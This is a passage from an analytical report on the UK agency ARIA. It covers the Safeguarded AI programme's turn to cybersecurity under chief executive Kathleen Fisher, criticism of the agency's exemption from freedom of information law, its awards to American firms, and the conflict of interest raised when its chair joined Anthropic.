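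ARIA has also stopped other work early. Gur told MPs that Suraj Bramhavar, the first director to launch a programme, had decided within six months that two of his projects were not what he had expected, and ARIA moved to close them. Bramhavar had seen the teams at work, whereas Dalrymple acted on a forecast about frontier models before he had full proposals to read, and the people who agreed with him were colleagues.

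A panel of machine-learning researchers with control of the budget would probably have kept the machine learning and cut the category theory, so the programme that remains reflects its directors' judgement more than the field's.

### Kathleen Fisher and the turn to cybersecurity

Fisher spent seven years as a programme director at DARPA, where she led HACMS. ARIA advertised Gur's job in July 2025 and received 330 applications. Fisher took over in February 2026, and the agency opened its £20m cybersecurity call three months later. The Sociable reported that in August she called the research area containing Safeguarded AI her "personal area of expertise".

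The programme's turn to cybersecurity began before Fisher became chief executive. Dalrymple proposed a verified firewall in November 2025, while Gur was still in charge, and Gur had already approved the end of the machine-learning award, so Fisher could not have ordered either decision as chief executive.

Fisher's selection may still have had some influence on the change. Dalrymple cited HACMS in that interview and called Fisher "our incoming CEO", so he knew that the next person to approve his budget had already shown that verified software could resist attack. That may have made cybersecurity more attractive than other uses of the tools. This is an inference from timing, and nobody involved has said it. HACMS was also an obvious precedent for anyone proposing verified security software, and ARIA's stated reasons, faster feedback and the rapid progress of AI, are enough to explain the change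 without Fisher. Internal plans from before her selection would help settle the question.

Fisher's effect since February is easier to reason about than to measure. Gur, a materials scientist, had to rely on other people's views of the mathematics. Fisher can tell a useful theorem about software from an empty one, which should make it harder for a director to fund elaborate work that leads nowhere. She has less experience, though, with the category theory that the first awards paid for. She is also a formal-methods expert overseeing a director who believes in formal methods, so neither is likely to ask whether the whole approach is worth the money.

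She is also under pressure to show results. In Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026), Fisher says the main difference between ARIA and DARPA is that "Aria still has to prove its existence". Unlike a definition of a modelling language, a firewall that survives a week of attacks would help make that case to Parliament. ARIA's leaders therefore have a reason to favour the firewall whether or not they think it is the better research.

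### Freedom of information

Critics of ARIA's exemption from freedom of information law have a strong argument, because the agency gives individuals so much power. If one person can overrule the reviewers, outsiders need to know how often that happens and why. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, pointed out that DARPA, the model for ARIA, is subject to American freedom of information law. She made a more general version of the argument in 2021, before ARIA existed, when, according to Hansard, she welcomed witnesses' description of oversight as "an enabler rather than a burden".

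Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP, asked whether ARIA could request £100m from its sponsoring department with "no questions asked". Clifford replied that ARIA explains what the money is for, but that the department gives no separate approval.

ARIA argues that its exemption from freedom of information law does not have to mean secrecy. Clifford said the agency is "building in public", and that he prefers this to an ARIA that answered requests but published much less. Its programme on cooling the climate has published even the funded proposals and contracts. Amin and Wichers report that their organisation, Democracy for Sale, won a legal challenge establishing that ARIA must answer requests for environmental information. The government told the House of Lords in July 2025 that the agency publishes all its responses.

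ARIA publishes a lot, including some material that a freedom of information request would not normally produce. But it chooses what to publish, and the public cannot use freedom of information law to request the rest. No one could make ARIA say, for example, when the machine-learning applicants learned that their competition was over, or what reviewers thought of the theory proposals. The ruling on environmental information is unlikely to help with either question.

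### American companies

Amin and Wichers found that £52m (13%) of the roughly £400m that ARIA had allocated in two years went to 12 firms with American headquarters. Three of the firms had set up British arms just before winning their awards. One of these, the investment firm Pillar VC, received £10.9m one day after setting up its British arm. Rain Neuromorphics, which was developing energy-efficient AI hardware, received almost £9m. It is unclear whether the company is still trading, and ARIA has closed one of the company's two contracts. ARIA does not usually take shares or intellectual property in return for its money.

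Critics argue that foreign investors may profit from research whose risk British taxpayers carry. Lord Drayson, a former science minister, put this to Fisher in the Lords in September 2026. Most of ARIA's "activation partners", the organisations it pays to help turn research into companies, are American. Drayson feared that they would become "acquisition partners" and that ARIA's best inventions would make money for investors abroad.

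ARIA says that it funds foreign organisations to bring their skills to the UK, and that its contracts ensure the UK benefits. Fisher told Drayson that the partners have to set up in the UK and invest all the money there. She thought that a young company's survival mattered more than where its investors live, and that keeping such companies in Britain was not ARIA's job alone. Some recipients support her account, including Normal Computing, which says it has put about one and a half times its £6m award back into the UK.

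On the question of other funders, MPs are moving towards Drayson's position. In October 2026 the Public Accounts Committee's *UK could be left on sidelines of global tech race* called UK Research and Innovation far too cautious about intellectual property and urged it to consider taking more stakes in the companies it funds. The same reasoning would apply to ARIA, though the committee was not discussing it.

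None of the awards Amin and Wichers describe is for proof-based safety, but Safeguarded AI raises a similar question because Dalrymple wanted to give its tools away to frontier AI companies, most of which are American. A shareholding or royalty would not help in that case, so ARIA would have to argue that Britain gains from safer software wherever the companies are.

### The chair's job at Anthropic

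In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, announced that Clifford was joining it. He intended to remain chair of ARIA. Two days later Onwurah wrote to the government that this created "a clear conflict of interest", since much of ARIA's research involves AI (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked how the government would prevent commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

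McDonald (2026), the minister responsible for ARIA, replied that officials had known since 31 July and had agreed safeguards with Clifford in August. Clifford resigned on 6 September, four days after the announcement, and the minister let him stay until 6 November for an orderly handover. During that time he had to keep out of decisions that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, and ARIA could not agree any partnership with the company. Fisher told the Lords that she understood the concern but that ARIA had played no part in the decision.

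The dispute matters to Safeguarded AI because the programme now depends on frontier models instead of training its own. Some of what its cybersecurity teams spend on computing probably goes to companies such as Anthropic. ARIA announced the teams' awards on 29 October, while Clifford was still chair. There is no evidence that he influenced the awards, and he had told MPs a year earlier that the board does not get involved in individual programmes or projects.

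A chair has more influence through the choice of chief executive, who approves the directors' main decisions. A conflict of interest at the top could therefore affect the agency even if nobody interfered in an individual award. The rules for directors were also incomplete in 2025. Directors could not fund anything in which they had a financial interest, but when Malthouse asked what would stop one from leaving to join an organisation he or she had funded, Gur said ARIA was still writing the policy.
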